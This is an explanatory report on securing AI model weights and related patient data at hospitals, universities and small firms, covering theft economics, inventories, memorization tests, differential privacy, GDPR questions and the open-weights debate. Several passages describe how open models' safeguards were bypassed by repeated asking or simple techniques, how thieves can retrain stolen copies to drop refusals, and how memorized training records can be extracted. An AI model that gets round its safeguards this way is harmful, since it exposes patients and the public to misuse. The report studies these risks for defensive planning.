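# Protecting AI model weights held by hospitals, universities and small firms

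## Model weights and the organizations that hold them

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model has learned. A modern model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula in which simple units pass signals to one another, and each weight sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights account for most of the difference in how well models do tasks such as summarizing a patient file or drafting a letter. They are stored on a disk as one or a few files.

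Most people use capable models over the internet, on servers that the company behind the model controls. Hospitals, universities and small firms increasingly also run models on-premises, meaning on hardware in their own building or data center. An organization whose main business is treating patients or teaching students then holds a copy of the weights. It has to protect that copy, and the records that pass through the model, with whatever security staff it has, which may be one person or nobody.

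### Training, running and stealing a model

Developers produce a model's weights by training a network on enormous amounts of text and images. Each time the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

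Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, takes much less computing than training it. The computer loads the weights into memory, takes in a user's text and calculates an answer without changing the weights. In a study of weight security, the policy research organization RAND (2024) put the cost of inference below half a cent for about 750 words. It cited a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, a leading model of the time.

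That difference in cost makes the file worth stealing. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only enough computing power for inference and the model's architecture (the layout of the network), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. The thief no longer needs the training data, the research staff or the giant cluster of chips.

The thief also escapes the supplier's supervision. When a customer uses a model over the internet, every request passes through the supplier's servers, where the supplier can log or refuse it, limit the number of requests, or close the account. None of these controls apply to a copy running on someone else's hardware, and the thief can retrain that copy to stop refusing harmful requests. The loss is permanent because the organization cannot cancel stolen weights as it would a stolen password, and the thief can keep making copies that work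 as well as the original.

There is little public evidence that model weights have been stolen. RAND knew of one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had leaked irretrievably, and cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Both findings can be true if a leak does not count as a theft, but neither covers cases that victims kept quiet or never noticed.

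The size of model files protects small organizations from theft less than it protects the leading AI companies. RAND assumes that the largest models fill terabytes of storage, which makes unauthorized copying easier to notice. Models that fit on a hospital's server are smaller. A model with 90 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 180 gigabytes, which fits easily on a portable drive, and compressed versions take up much less.

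### Closed, open and fine-tuned weights

Whether a theft matters depends first on whether the weights were secret. Closed weights are those the supplier keeps secret, even when a copy runs at a customer's site. Open weights are those the developer publishes for anyone to download, as Meta did with its Llama models and DeepSeek did with R1. People often call such models "open source", but Bengio and colleagues note that most developers publish the weights without the training code or data, and some attach restrictive licenses.

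Publishing a model's weights, like having them stolen, cannot be undone. RAND sees no value in securing specific copies of a model once it is public, which is clearly right as far as secrecy is concerned. Holders of open weights still have reason to protect the integrity of their files, meaning that nobody has altered them without permission, because a tampered model could give clinicians wrong answers. RAND calls integrity important but leaves it outside the scope of its study.

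A few weeks of fine-tuning can turn a public model into one that an organization needs to protect. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on one's own data, as when a hospital trains a general model on its collection of radiology images. It produces either a new set of weights or a small add-on file called an adapter. The fine-tuned version may exist nowhere else, and it can retain traces of the records used to train it.

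### The supplier, the holder and the people in the data

The supplier is the company or group that trained the model and passes it on. If closed weights leak, their supplier could lose the commercial advantage it paid for and its control over how people use the model. A supplier of open weights has already given up both.

The holder is the organization that keeps a copy of the weights on its premises or in its cloud account. It worries about fines, lawsuits, its reputation, and the service going down on a busy day. If it runs closed weights, its contract with the supplier may also require it to keep them secret.

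Model security also affects the patients, students or customers whose data the model processes. They rarely know which model is in use and have little say in how it is protected. They can lose their privacy, and a leaked diagnosis cannot be made private again. Patients can also be harmed if an attack disrupts or corrupts a system their care depends on.

The term "AI security" covers both the supplier's interest in its model and patients' interest in their records, but a theft can harm one without harming the other. An intruder who copies only the weights of a closed model harms the supplier without exposing patients' records. If the model is open-weight, copying a month of conversations with it can expose patients' information without harming the supplier. A small security team that focuses on the weights file may therefore be protecting the wrong asset.

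### Why the model sits in the building

University Medicine Magdeburg, a German university hospital with about 5,500 staff, opened an on-premises AI service to employees in March 2025. Its data team installed an open-weight Llama model with 90 billion weights on one server with a single Nvidia H100, a graphics processor (GPU) built for AI work. Grünig (2026), in *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model*, reports a survey of the service's users two months after the launch. Of 322 registered users, 91 gave complete answers. About six in ten of these respondents used the service at least once a week, and 44 percent estimated that it saved them half an hour or more per week. Enthusiasts were probably more likely to reply, as Grünig acknowledges. The survey did not cover security, but it is decent evidence that a hospital can run such a service on one GPU and that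 a fair number of staff find it useful.

The hospital hosted the model itself mainly to protect data. Grünig argues that ChatGPT and many other cloud tools train on what users type and so fail the standards a hospital must meet, but this is too broad, since business contracts with the large providers commonly exclude such training. European data protection law (the GDPR) allows outside processors under suitable contracts, and Grünig accepts that virtual machines in a secure European cloud might offer a better balance of cost and control. But the hospital also wanted its scientists to send large volumes of patient data directly to the model, and to be independent of outside providers. Contracts can also lead an organization to host its own model, when a research partner or corporate customer provides data on condition that no third party sees them.

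Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describes a case similar to Magdeburg's. A European university hospital used the open-weight model Qwen3-235B to build an on-premises assistant into its patient record system. After a pilot with 28 physicians, 1,028 people used it over five months. The assistant draws on patient data to answer questions, so a break-in could expose far more than the text clinicians type.

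Hospitals also have to consider what staff do when no approved tool exists. ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026) reports that an American health care organization blocked an outside clinical tool after finding that a physician had entered information from more than 100 patient records. An on-premises model gives staff an alternative, and the gap in quality between on-premises and cloud models has narrowed. In September 2026, ICT&health's *On-premise medical AI nears cloud model performance* described an on-premises medical system whose diagnostic performance came close to that of a cloud model.

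The evidence on cost conflicts. Grünig calculated that the Magdeburg server costs about €150 per million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), against €10 to €15 for output from a public cloud service. The calculation assumes two years of operation, 12 hours each working day, at 25.3 tokens per second. A faster text-only model would roughly halve the cost per token. If 25.3 is the speed of a single conversation, serving several users at once would lower the cost further. However, Grünig left out maintenance, upgrades and security patches, which would raise the cost and are the expenses that a holder with a small team finds hardest to meet.

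Hardware vendors, by contrast, present cost as a reason to bring AI work in-house. In Knight (2026), *Model plane shifts on-prem as agentic AI favors owning compute*, Bryan Cantrill of Oxide, which sells on-premises computers, names economics as companies' main reason for doing so, with control over where models and data sit a close second. Brad Maltz, a speaker from another vendor, cites token bills and data sovereignty in Knight (2026), *GPUs alone won't carry enterprise AI pilots into production*. Both men have a commercial interest, but they could be right about their own customers. A large firm whose AI agents run around the clock keeps its chips busy, while a hospital's server may sit idle all night. Snider (2026), in *Dell, Microsoft target enterprise AI inference with Nvidia HGX B300*, notes that uncertain demand complicates the economics of owning GPUs. For a small organization,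 it seems safer to treat the extra cost as what it pays for control than to expect savings.

Software for running AI models locally is becoming easier to buy. According to InfoQ's *Microsoft Makes Foundry Local and GitHub Enterprise Local Generally Available* (2026), Microsoft has made one such product, Foundry Local, generally available on its on-premises platform.

### What "under-resourced" means in practice

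An organization can buy a model easily and still lack the staff to secure it. The best descriptions of under-resourced holders come from American health care. Small firms and many university departments probably face similar limits, though this is an assumption. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *On the Edge* (2025) defines a resource-constrained provider as one for which money, geography or the makeup of its patient population hinders both care and cybersecurity. It reports that only 14 percent of health care organizations in general say their IT security teams are fully staffed.

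The council's task group interviewed 42 executives in 31 states. One of its members, the consultant Jackie Mattingly, described rural hospitals with "two to five people doing the work of 20" in TechTarget's *Understaffed, underfunded*. Jim Roeder, who runs IT at a rural health system in Minnesota, said that everyone at such a hospital probably does five jobs in a day. He also described the choice between buying security software and buying a new scanner that brings in patients and revenue. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a think tank, said in *Request for Information* (2026), a comment to the US health department, that many organizations lack even one dedicated security professional. Its source is an old article, from 2017, about hospitals without a dedicated security *leader*, which is a weaker finding.

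Old equipment makes the shortage worse. In a 2026 vendor survey that HIPAA Journal covered, 28 percent of respondents ran medical devices that the manufacturer no longer supported, and 38 percent had devices that they were sometimes or often unable to patch. (HIPAA Journal and TechTarget also give 44 percent for unsupported devices with known, unpatched flaws. That cannot be a share of the same respondents, since it exceeds 28 percent.) Hospitals often cannot discard the old devices. MITRE's *Managing Legacy Medical Device Cybersecurity Risks* (2023) warns that simply removing them may endanger patients, and 24x7 reports that hospitals cannot take some of them offline for the days or weeks that replacement would take.

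A new AI server may share a network with these older devices, and an intruder who gets into an unpatched monitor can try to reach the server from there. Once a thousand clinicians rely on the model, nobody wants to restart the server for a security update either.

Outside vendors are the remaining weakness. FDD cites the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, a payment processor that handled an estimated 40 percent of American medical claims. Its shutdown halted insurance payments to providers across the country for weeks, and no hospital could have prevented that by securing its own network. An on-premises model adds vendors, since someone has to supply the hardware, the model and the software that connects it to patient records. Some of these companies will want remote access for maintenance.

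### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Vendors will tell a holder with few staff that a product is encrypted, meaning that only someone with the right key can read the data. The holder needs to ask when the data are encrypted. Encryption at rest protects files on a disk, so a thief who steals the drive can't read them unless the key is with it. Encryption in transit protects data crossing a network, such as between a computer on a ward and the model's server.

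Encrypting weights in storage and in transit does not protect them while the model is running. An ordinary processor needs unencrypted weights to calculate an answer, so the server decrypts them and loads them into memory along with the patient's text. Anyone with full control of the server at that moment, whether an administrator or an intruder with an administrator's password, can copy both.

Encryption in use is meant to close this gap. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that keeps its memory encrypted and inaccessible even to the machine's administrator. Running programs this way is called confidential computing. Salvator (2026), in *NVIDIA and Microsoft Expand Accelerated Computing From Azure to Windows PCs*, writes that the two companies are extending it to larger AI systems to help protect models and data during processing, though this is NVIDIA's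 own account. InfoQ reports that Microsoft's on-premises platform now also offers confidential virtual machines. A hospital running an open-weight model would use such hardware to protect patients' text from intruders. A supplier of closed weights could also use it to keep the weights from the hospital's own administrators.

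## Listing the models held and what the loss of each would mean

An organization cannot protect copies it does not know about, so its first task is to inventory every copy of each model and the data that builds up around it. A spreadsheet is enough for a small hospital. Each entry gives the file's location and names an owner, who can decide who gets access and when to delete the file.

### What belongs on the list

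The weights on the main server are easy to list, but other copies are harder to find. Download tools often leave a copy in the home directory of whoever ran them, training software saves intermediate versions, and backups duplicate all of these files. An administrator can search the disks for very large files and for common file extensions such as .safetensors and .gguf. Adapters are easy to miss because they are often smaller than a gigabyte, yet an adapter may contain everything the model learned from the holder's own records.

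The list also needs the prompt log, which records what users typed and what the model answered. This log can expose staff as well as patients. University Hospital Bonn runs an on-premises language model service for more than 10,000 employees. Nowak, Laß and colleagues (2026) point out in *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* that the chat histories, prompts and server logs became data assets that need access rules and retention limits. The hospital's data protection officer allowed it to keep chats for at most 30 days. The works council, which represents staff, agreed to the service on condition that the hospital did not collect usage statistics to monitor employees.

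Many services also have a document index, a searchable store of passages from the holder's own files. The software adds relevant passages to a user's question before the model answers. Intruders can steal or alter such databases, as the radiologists' society RSNA warns in *An Additional Layer of Security Against Privacy-Related Risks*. An index of patient records contains the records themselves in readable form, whereas one of treatment guidelines usually contains no secrets.

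For each entry, the holder then asks three separate questions:

- What happens if a stranger reads the file? (secrecy, which security specialists call confidentiality)
- What happens if someone changes it without anyone noticing? (integrity)
- What happens if it is gone for a week? (availability)

It helps to write down who would be harmed in each case, which a single rating such as "critical" would hide.

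### Four models and their different risks

The first case is a model that a hospital has downloaded from its developer's public page. Its secrecy does not matter, since the file is already public. If the model never trained on the hospital's patients, its theft cannot carry the high risk of exposing patient information that RSNA assigns to stolen weights. Integrity matters most, and the hospital can check the file against the developer's published fingerprint. Availability depends more on the server than on the file, but developers sometimes withdraw old versions, so a hospital that has tested one version should keep a clean copy offline.

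Keeping a supplier's closed model secret, such as commercial software that reads chest X-rays, mainly protects the supplier. How much the supplier would lose from a leak depends on whether similar models are already public. A leak harms patients only if the supplier trained the model on patient records, and the hospital should ask in writing whether it did. The hospital's larger worry is availability, because it can't download another copy. After a disk failure it depends on the supplier, which may not respond if it is bankrupt. Integrity matters as much as it does for the public model, but the hospital often can't inspect the file and needs the supplier to do it.

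Keeping a model secret protects patients when the hospital has fine-tuned it on their records. If the base model is public, a thief needs only the adapter. The new file has no published fingerprint to check it against, so the hospital has to record its own when training ends. If the file is lost, the hospital can probably repeat the training in a few days, but only if it kept the training records and settings.

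A university laboratory may hold a model whose theft would endanger people outside the university. A biological design model proposes protein or DNA sequences with the properties a researcher requests, and one that helps design vaccines might also help someone design a toxin. If a model could do this, keeping its weights secret matters most. Altered weights would waste laboratory time, and losing the model would set the group back months, but neither would do much harm to outsiders, so the laboratory can reasonably keep fewer backups than usual.

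Research habits make an inventory hard to maintain, since students copy models to laptops and shared cluster directories and later graduate. The head of the laboratory should be listed as each model's owner. The inventory should also cover training data, because if the group made its model by training a public one on hazardous data, anyone with that data and some computing power can recreate it.

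### How a fine-tuned model can reveal its training records

The model trained on patient records is the hardest of these to rate, because the holder has to judge how much of the records someone could extract from it. Researchers measure this by checking whether the model reproduces text from its training records and whether they can tell that a particular record was among them.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned two models with 8 billion weights each to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. They deliberately left identifying details in the records. They then gave the models the opening of a training record and counted how often the continuation matched at least 30 consecutive tokens of patient text. This happened in 2 to 5 percent of cases with a 50-token opening and in 28 to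 31 percent with a 500-token opening. Before fine-tuning, the same models' rates were zero with the short opening and 7 to 9 percent with the long one, presumably because much hospital text is boilerplate. Fine-tuning therefore accounts for about 21 percentage points of the rate with the long opening.

One of the models also reproduced 3,192 identifying details in 10,000 responses: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. This does not mean that 3,192 patients were exposed, since some of the names, judging by the examples, belong to doctors who signed reports. Li and colleagues give this count only for the fine-tuned model, so some of the ages may be correct by chance. An attacker would also need the opening of a record. But the researchers did not try attacks designed to extract as much as possible, so a determined thief could extract more.

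*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026), by a team at a Munich university hospital, reports far less leakage of names. The team trained models on 26,306 German discharge summaries and, separately, on 2,553 pathology reports. Names appeared only in the models' inputs, not in the outputs they were trained to produce. The researchers prompted the models with the 50 tokens before a name and checked the most likely continuation. Their main model, which has 1 billion weights, produced the right name once for the discharge summaries, which contain roughly 30,000 names, and never for the pathology reports.

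In the same study, the total for the discharge summaries rose to 11,754 when the researchers supplied the first character of the name and counted any name from the collection as a hit. The untuned model, which had never trained on those records, reached 9,638, so most of these hits are probably common German names that any model would guess.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a specific surname is much harder to reproduce than an age or a stock phrase. Neither suggests that stealing a fine-tuned model is as bad as stealing the patient database. The risk grows if the thief already holds part of the training data, such as anonymized records. Szep and colleagues assume an attacker of this kind, who uses the model to fill in missing names. A hospital that shares de-identified records with researchers may already have given out what this attacker needs.

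The other kind of test, membership inference, can do harm without recovering any text. If a hospital trained a model only on the records of patients at its HIV clinic, learning that someone's record was in the training set reveals their diagnosis. The test works because a model usually assigns higher probability to text it was trained on than to similar text it was not trained on.

*Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an attacker could identify the training data of Llemr, a model that answers questions about hospital records. The researchers compared 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from the training data with 10,000 the model had not seen. Their score ranked a training pair above an unseen one 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1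 percent of unseen pairs, the test caught 1.5 percent of the training pairs. Rewording the pairs made almost no difference, so an attacker would not need the exact text. This is a weak signal, though a patient with many entries in the training data could be easier to detect than a single pair.

Other models leak much more. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) includes results for an established test that looks only at the words to which a model assigns the lowest probability. With the same 3-billion-weight Llama model and the same 1 percent rate of false alarms, the test identified 41 percent of training examples from one medical dataset and 2 percent from another. A hospital can't rely on a low figure from someone else's model, so it has to test its own or assume that it leaks.

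### What removing names and adding noise achieve

Removing names before training is standard practice and limits the harm from whatever the model later reproduces, but it leaves other sensitive details in the data. Li and colleagues read 200 outputs that overlapped with training records and found 98 sensitive details that fall outside the usual definition of an identifier, such as substance use, laboratory findings and family circumstances. A neighbor might recognize a patient from these. They also found 30 identifiers that an automatic detection tool had missed, but 23 of these were only the patient's sex. Removing names takes little computing. Removing dates and ages as well may lower the model's quality, because it then learns less about how an illness develops.

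Removing duplicate records also takes little effort. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, recommends it in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) because models tend to memorize repeated data first. But in the Munich discharge summaries, the number of times a name appeared explained less than 24 percent of the variation in how often the model output it. Removing duplicates is still worthwhile, but a hospital shouldn't rely on it to keep names from leaking.

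Differential privacy goes further by placing a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the trained model. Take two training sets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. A training method M is differentially private, with parameters ε and δ, if for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When ε and δ are small, the model would probably have come out much the same without any one record. The training software achieves this by capping each record's influence on every update of the weights and adding random noise. In their main comparisons, Szep and colleagues set ε to 6 and δ to 0.00001. Since e^6 is about 403, the formal guarantee is loose, although the protection in practice can be better. The guarantee also applies to each document rather than each patient, so a patient with ten discharge summaries gets less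 protection than a patient with one.

Differential privacy reduced quality much more on one of the two clinical datasets than on the other. On the discharge summaries, where the model wrote follow-up plans, it lowered the average quality score from 0.72 to 0.70, about a tenth of what fine-tuning had gained. Across repeated runs, the average number of names from the collection that the model produced (without the first-character hint) fell from 1,562 to 327. On the much smaller set of pathology reports, the score fell from 0.86 to 0.55, which wiped out more than half the benefit of fine-tuning. That model had not given any correct names in the basic test even without differential privacy, so the hospital would have lost much of the model's quality for little benefit. Small collections probably suffer more from the noise, although the two datasets also differed in their tasks.

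Differential privacy was also less effective on a larger model, with 8 billion weights. The researchers got better results on that model by training it, after fine-tuning, to prefer text with the personal details masked. In a single run, the count of names from the collection fell from 5,469 to 18. This method offers no mathematical guarantee, and a thief who has the weights might be able to reverse its effect with more training.

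A small team may be better off not training on patient records. Li and colleagues mention document indexes as an alternative. The index needs strict protection, but the hospital can limit who searches it and delete one patient's entries, which is hard to do with weights.

### Whether weights are personal data

European authorities disagree about whether weights can themselves be personal data. If they are, the GDPR applies to them as it does to a patient record, so a hospital needs a legal basis for keeping them and has to secure them. If someone extracts personal data from the model, the hospital may have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours. In serious cases, France's CNIL can order the hospital to retrain or delete the model.

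The data protection authorities of Hamburg and Denmark hold that language models do not contain personal data, because training turns text into abstract numbers and probabilities. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) disagrees, arguing that a model that memorizes personal data could itself count as personal data.

In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep the GDPR applied consistently across Europe, chose a case-by-case test for whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. The model qualifies only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract any person's data from the weights, and very unlikely that answers to queries would reveal it, whether or not the user intended that. The assessment covers all means that someone is reasonably likely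 to use, and it must consider people who were never supposed to have the model, including thieves. The EDPB accepts that an internal model may need less testing than a public one, but the CNIL adds that restricting access does not by itself make a model anonymous.

Later decisions have made the answer depend more on who holds the data. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* on pseudonymized data, in which codes replace names. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) reads the judgment to mean that such data may fall outside the GDPR for some recipients, depending on who has the means to identify people. The EDPB published draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) in July 2026. Under the draft, the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another, according to the law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).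 If authorities apply this reasoning to weights, it will help an outside researcher who receives a model more than the hospital that trained it, because the hospital still has the original records and can match the model's output to them.

Courts have considered what weights contain mainly in copyright cases, and they have disagreed. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) compares two rulings from November 2025. The Munich court found that OpenAI's model had memorized song lyrics. The High Court in London accepted that the image generator Stable Diffusion does not store its training images, noting that about 220 terabytes of images could not fit into 3.44 gigabytes of weights. In 2026 the Munich court again largely sided with the music rights society GEMA, this time against the music generator Suno, according to Conventus Law.

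The EU's Court of Justice may not settle the matter soon. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), its adviser in a case against Google called the questions about training hypothetical and recommended that the Court leave them aside. In October 2026, EU member states also approved an amendment to the GDPR that the campaign group noyb (2026) says creates large loopholes for AI.

The London court's argument from size is much weaker for a hospital's fine-tuned model. An adapter trained on a few thousand letters can be larger than the letters themselves, so it has room for much of their text. The CNIL's warning signs include a high number of weights relative to the training data and fine-tuning on personal data. In one of its examples, a hospital trains a model on pseudonymized reports and finds that simple queries extract personal data from the earlier, public training set. The hospital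 can then try harder attacks to learn whether the medical reports leak too, or assume that they do. The second choice, which means protecting the adapter as if it were the letters, is cheaper and safer for a hospital with nobody qualified to run such attacks.

### An inventory for a 300-bed hospital

Suppose that an invented 300-bed hospital has four IT staff and one AI server. The server runs an open-weight chat model with an adapter that drafts discharge letters. A data scientist trained the adapter on 12,000 old letters after removing the names. The radiology department uses a supplier's closed model to read X-rays. The hospital's inventory might look like this:

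| Item | Owner | Location | Secrecy | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, as downloaded | IT manager | AI server; clean copy on an offline disk | None: public | High: wrong answers could harm patients | Medium: reload within a day |
| Adapter for discharge letters | Chief medical information officer | AI server | High: may reveal patients | High: errors end up in letters | Medium: retrain within a week |
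| Test copy of chat model with adapter | Data scientist | Office workstation | High: may reveal patients | None: not in use | None: not in use |
| 12,000 training letters | Medical records manager | Research file share | High: patients' histories | Medium: affects retraining | Medium: needed for retraining |
| Closed X-ray model | Head of radiology | Supplier's machine in radiology | High: supplier's trade secret | High: missed findings | High: only the supplier can restore it |
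| Prompt log, kept for 30 days | Data protection officer | AI server | High: patients and staff | Medium: evidence after a break-in | Low |
| Index of treatment guidelines | Chief pharmacist | AI server | Low | High: wrong doses | Medium: rebuild in hours |
| Index of patient records | Medical records manager | AI server | High: readable records | High: wrong patient history | Medium: rebuild overnight |
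| Monthly server backup, kept for a year | IT manager | Outside backup company | High: includes adapter, log and indexes | High: needed for a clean restore | High: needed after an attack |

Seven of the nine items need to be kept secret, six to protect patients and one to protect the supplier. The chat model, probably the largest file on the server, doesn't need to be secret. Two problems are easy to fix. The data scientist can delete the test copy today. The backup company keeps prompts for up to a year after the server has deleted them. The IT manager can stop this by leaving the log out of the monthly backup and asking the company to erase the old copies.

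## Deciding whether secrecy matters when similar models are public

The hypothetical hospital keeps the X-ray model in its inventory secret only to protect the supplier. If another developer publishes a model that reads X-rays equally well, or is likely to within months, a thief could download that one instead, so it is no longer clear what the hospital and the supplier gain by guarding theirs.

One way to decide is to estimate the marginal risk of a leak, which is the harm it would add beyond the harm people can already do with public models and other technology. If a stolen model writes convincing scam emails, but so do a dozen models that anyone can download, the theft adds almost nothing to fraud. Policymakers mostly use marginal risk to judge whether developers should publish weights. In 2024 the US government's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, relied on this method when it advised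 against restricting open weights for the time being. Models have improved so much since then that the agency's conclusion is now mainly of historical interest, but the method is still in use.

One weakness of the method, which Bengio and colleagues point out, is that small increases in risk can add up. If ten releases in a row each raise a risk by 5 percent, the total increase is 63 percent, even though no single increase looks alarming.

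The other weakness is that some harms depend on having one particular model's weights. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers may use open-weight models to find flaws in similar closed ones, and the closed model's own weights would make this easier. Someone who steals the X-ray model could search for small changes to an image that make it miss a tumor, then try them on hospitals that still use it. A public model with the same accuracy would be less useful for this.

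### The dispute over publishing weights

Whether an equivalent public model exists depends on developers continuing to publish their weights, and people disagree about whether they should. Supporters of open weights argue first that many universities and countries that could never afford to train a leading model can adapt one that someone else has trained. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language under a license that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Krikorian argues that no commercial supplier would have offered this because the language has almost no market.

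The privacy and independence that University Medicine Magdeburg wanted matter more to a hospital. Outside researchers also benefit from open weights. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses them in some of its safety research, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026.

AISI also sets out the case against publishing weights. The developer permanently gives up the same controls over users that it would lose in a theft, and the safeguards left inside the model are often easy to remove. These safeguards hardly hindered AISI when it tested recent open models on hacking tasks. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, the testers simply asked again a few times.

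Anthropic, which sells closed models, makes a similar complaint about GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai that can build working cyberattacks by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts but failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models.

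Krikorian suspects the motives behind such warnings, arguing in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that the heads of American AI companies would have little reason to lobby against open weights unless they feared the competition. He may be right about the lobbying, but that doesn't make the warnings false. AISI, which has no model to sell, also found the safeguards on open models weak.

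The two sides also disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from a powerful public model. Clem Delangue heads Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open models, which used an earlier GLM model to defend itself during a security breach. He argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated and says a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

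Papadatos's argument is the stronger one for hospitals. Hugging Face employs engineers who can start using a new model during an attack, but a rural hospital with two IT staff does not. In research by Epoch AI, listed in its *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. A hospital that takes months to install updates faces this danger whether or not it runs an AI model.

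The dispute, however, mainly concerns models that could help someone carry out a serious attack. Bengio and colleagues accept that the benefits of openness may outweigh the risks for models too weak to be dangerous, and a model that only drafts discharge letters probably belongs in that group. Open models also seem likely to keep appearing, since, according to Krikorian, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

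### How far open models trail closed ones

The newest general estimate, from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), is that open models are about three months behind closed ones. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. A publicly available closed model had first reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures depend on the day chosen. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and the figure will keep growing until a better open model appears.

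Averaging over many days gives a steadier estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated the lag for every day from January to late May 2026 and found an average of four months. It counted an open model as having caught up when the closed model was not clearly better, given the uncertainty in the scores. When it required the open model to have the higher score, the average rose to six months.

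Both estimates probably understate how far open models lag. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't see, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. The undated analysis *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on nine public tests and eight to ten months on eight private ones. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026.

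General scores can also mislead about the abilities that would make a leak dangerous. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was only 95 days behind at its release by Raschka's measure. But in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it did much worse than the leading closed models at turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into attacks. The most serious outcome is running any program the attacker chooses on the victim's computer. Kimi K3 achieved this for none of 41 flaws, while the best closed models did so for 20 on average.

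Estimates for hacking alone have therefore been longer. In July 2026, AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry estimated six to seven months that October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Moonshot's newer model matches a closed Anthropic model from June 2026 on three simulated networks. Moonshot published the weights in November, so the lag in that case was about five months.

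Six months is a reasonable planning figure for a closed general-purpose model's lead over public models at launch. A closed model that has been on sale for five months has perhaps one month of that lead left. Hospitals often keep software for years, so the closed model in a radiology department may have no lead. The most advanced developers have stronger, unreleased models that would give a thief a longer lead, but these are unlikely to be on a hospital's server.

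None of these estimates covers specialized models. A company that trained its X-ray model on an archive nobody else has may stay ahead for years, and comparisons of chatbots won't show this.

### A six-month lead and a two-year lead

The length of the lead affects the harm more than one might expect. Suppose that a thief copies a closed model some time after its launch and needs a while to set it up. If the stolen copy then causes a constant amount of extra harm each month until an equally able public model appears, the total is roughly:

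extra harm = h × (L − a − s)

Here h is the extra harm per month. L is the model's lead at launch, a is its age when stolen and s is the thief's setup time, all in months. If the result is negative, the leak adds no harm on this measure.

Suppose a thief steals a model two months after launch and needs one month to set it up. If the model has a six-month lead over public models, the thief gets three months of use that public models would not have allowed. A two-year lead gives the thief 21 months. The lead is four times as long, but the extra harm is seven times as large.

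The monthly harm would probably also be higher, because a model two years ahead can do more things that public models can't. On Epoch AI's scale, the best closed models led the best open ones by an average of 8 points in early 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scores 158, which is 29 points higher than the November 2024 version of GPT-4o.

The formula treats every month as equally harmful, but the first months may be much worse. A lead gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools. Anthropic tried to use its lead this way in April 2026, when it judged its Claude Mythos Preview model too good at hacking for general release and gave it only to selected defenders. According to Fasano and colleagues, those defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the same researchers found that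 GLM-5.3, a model anyone could download, also had strong hacking abilities. If Mythos Preview had leaked in April, attackers would have had it while most of those flaws were still unfixed.

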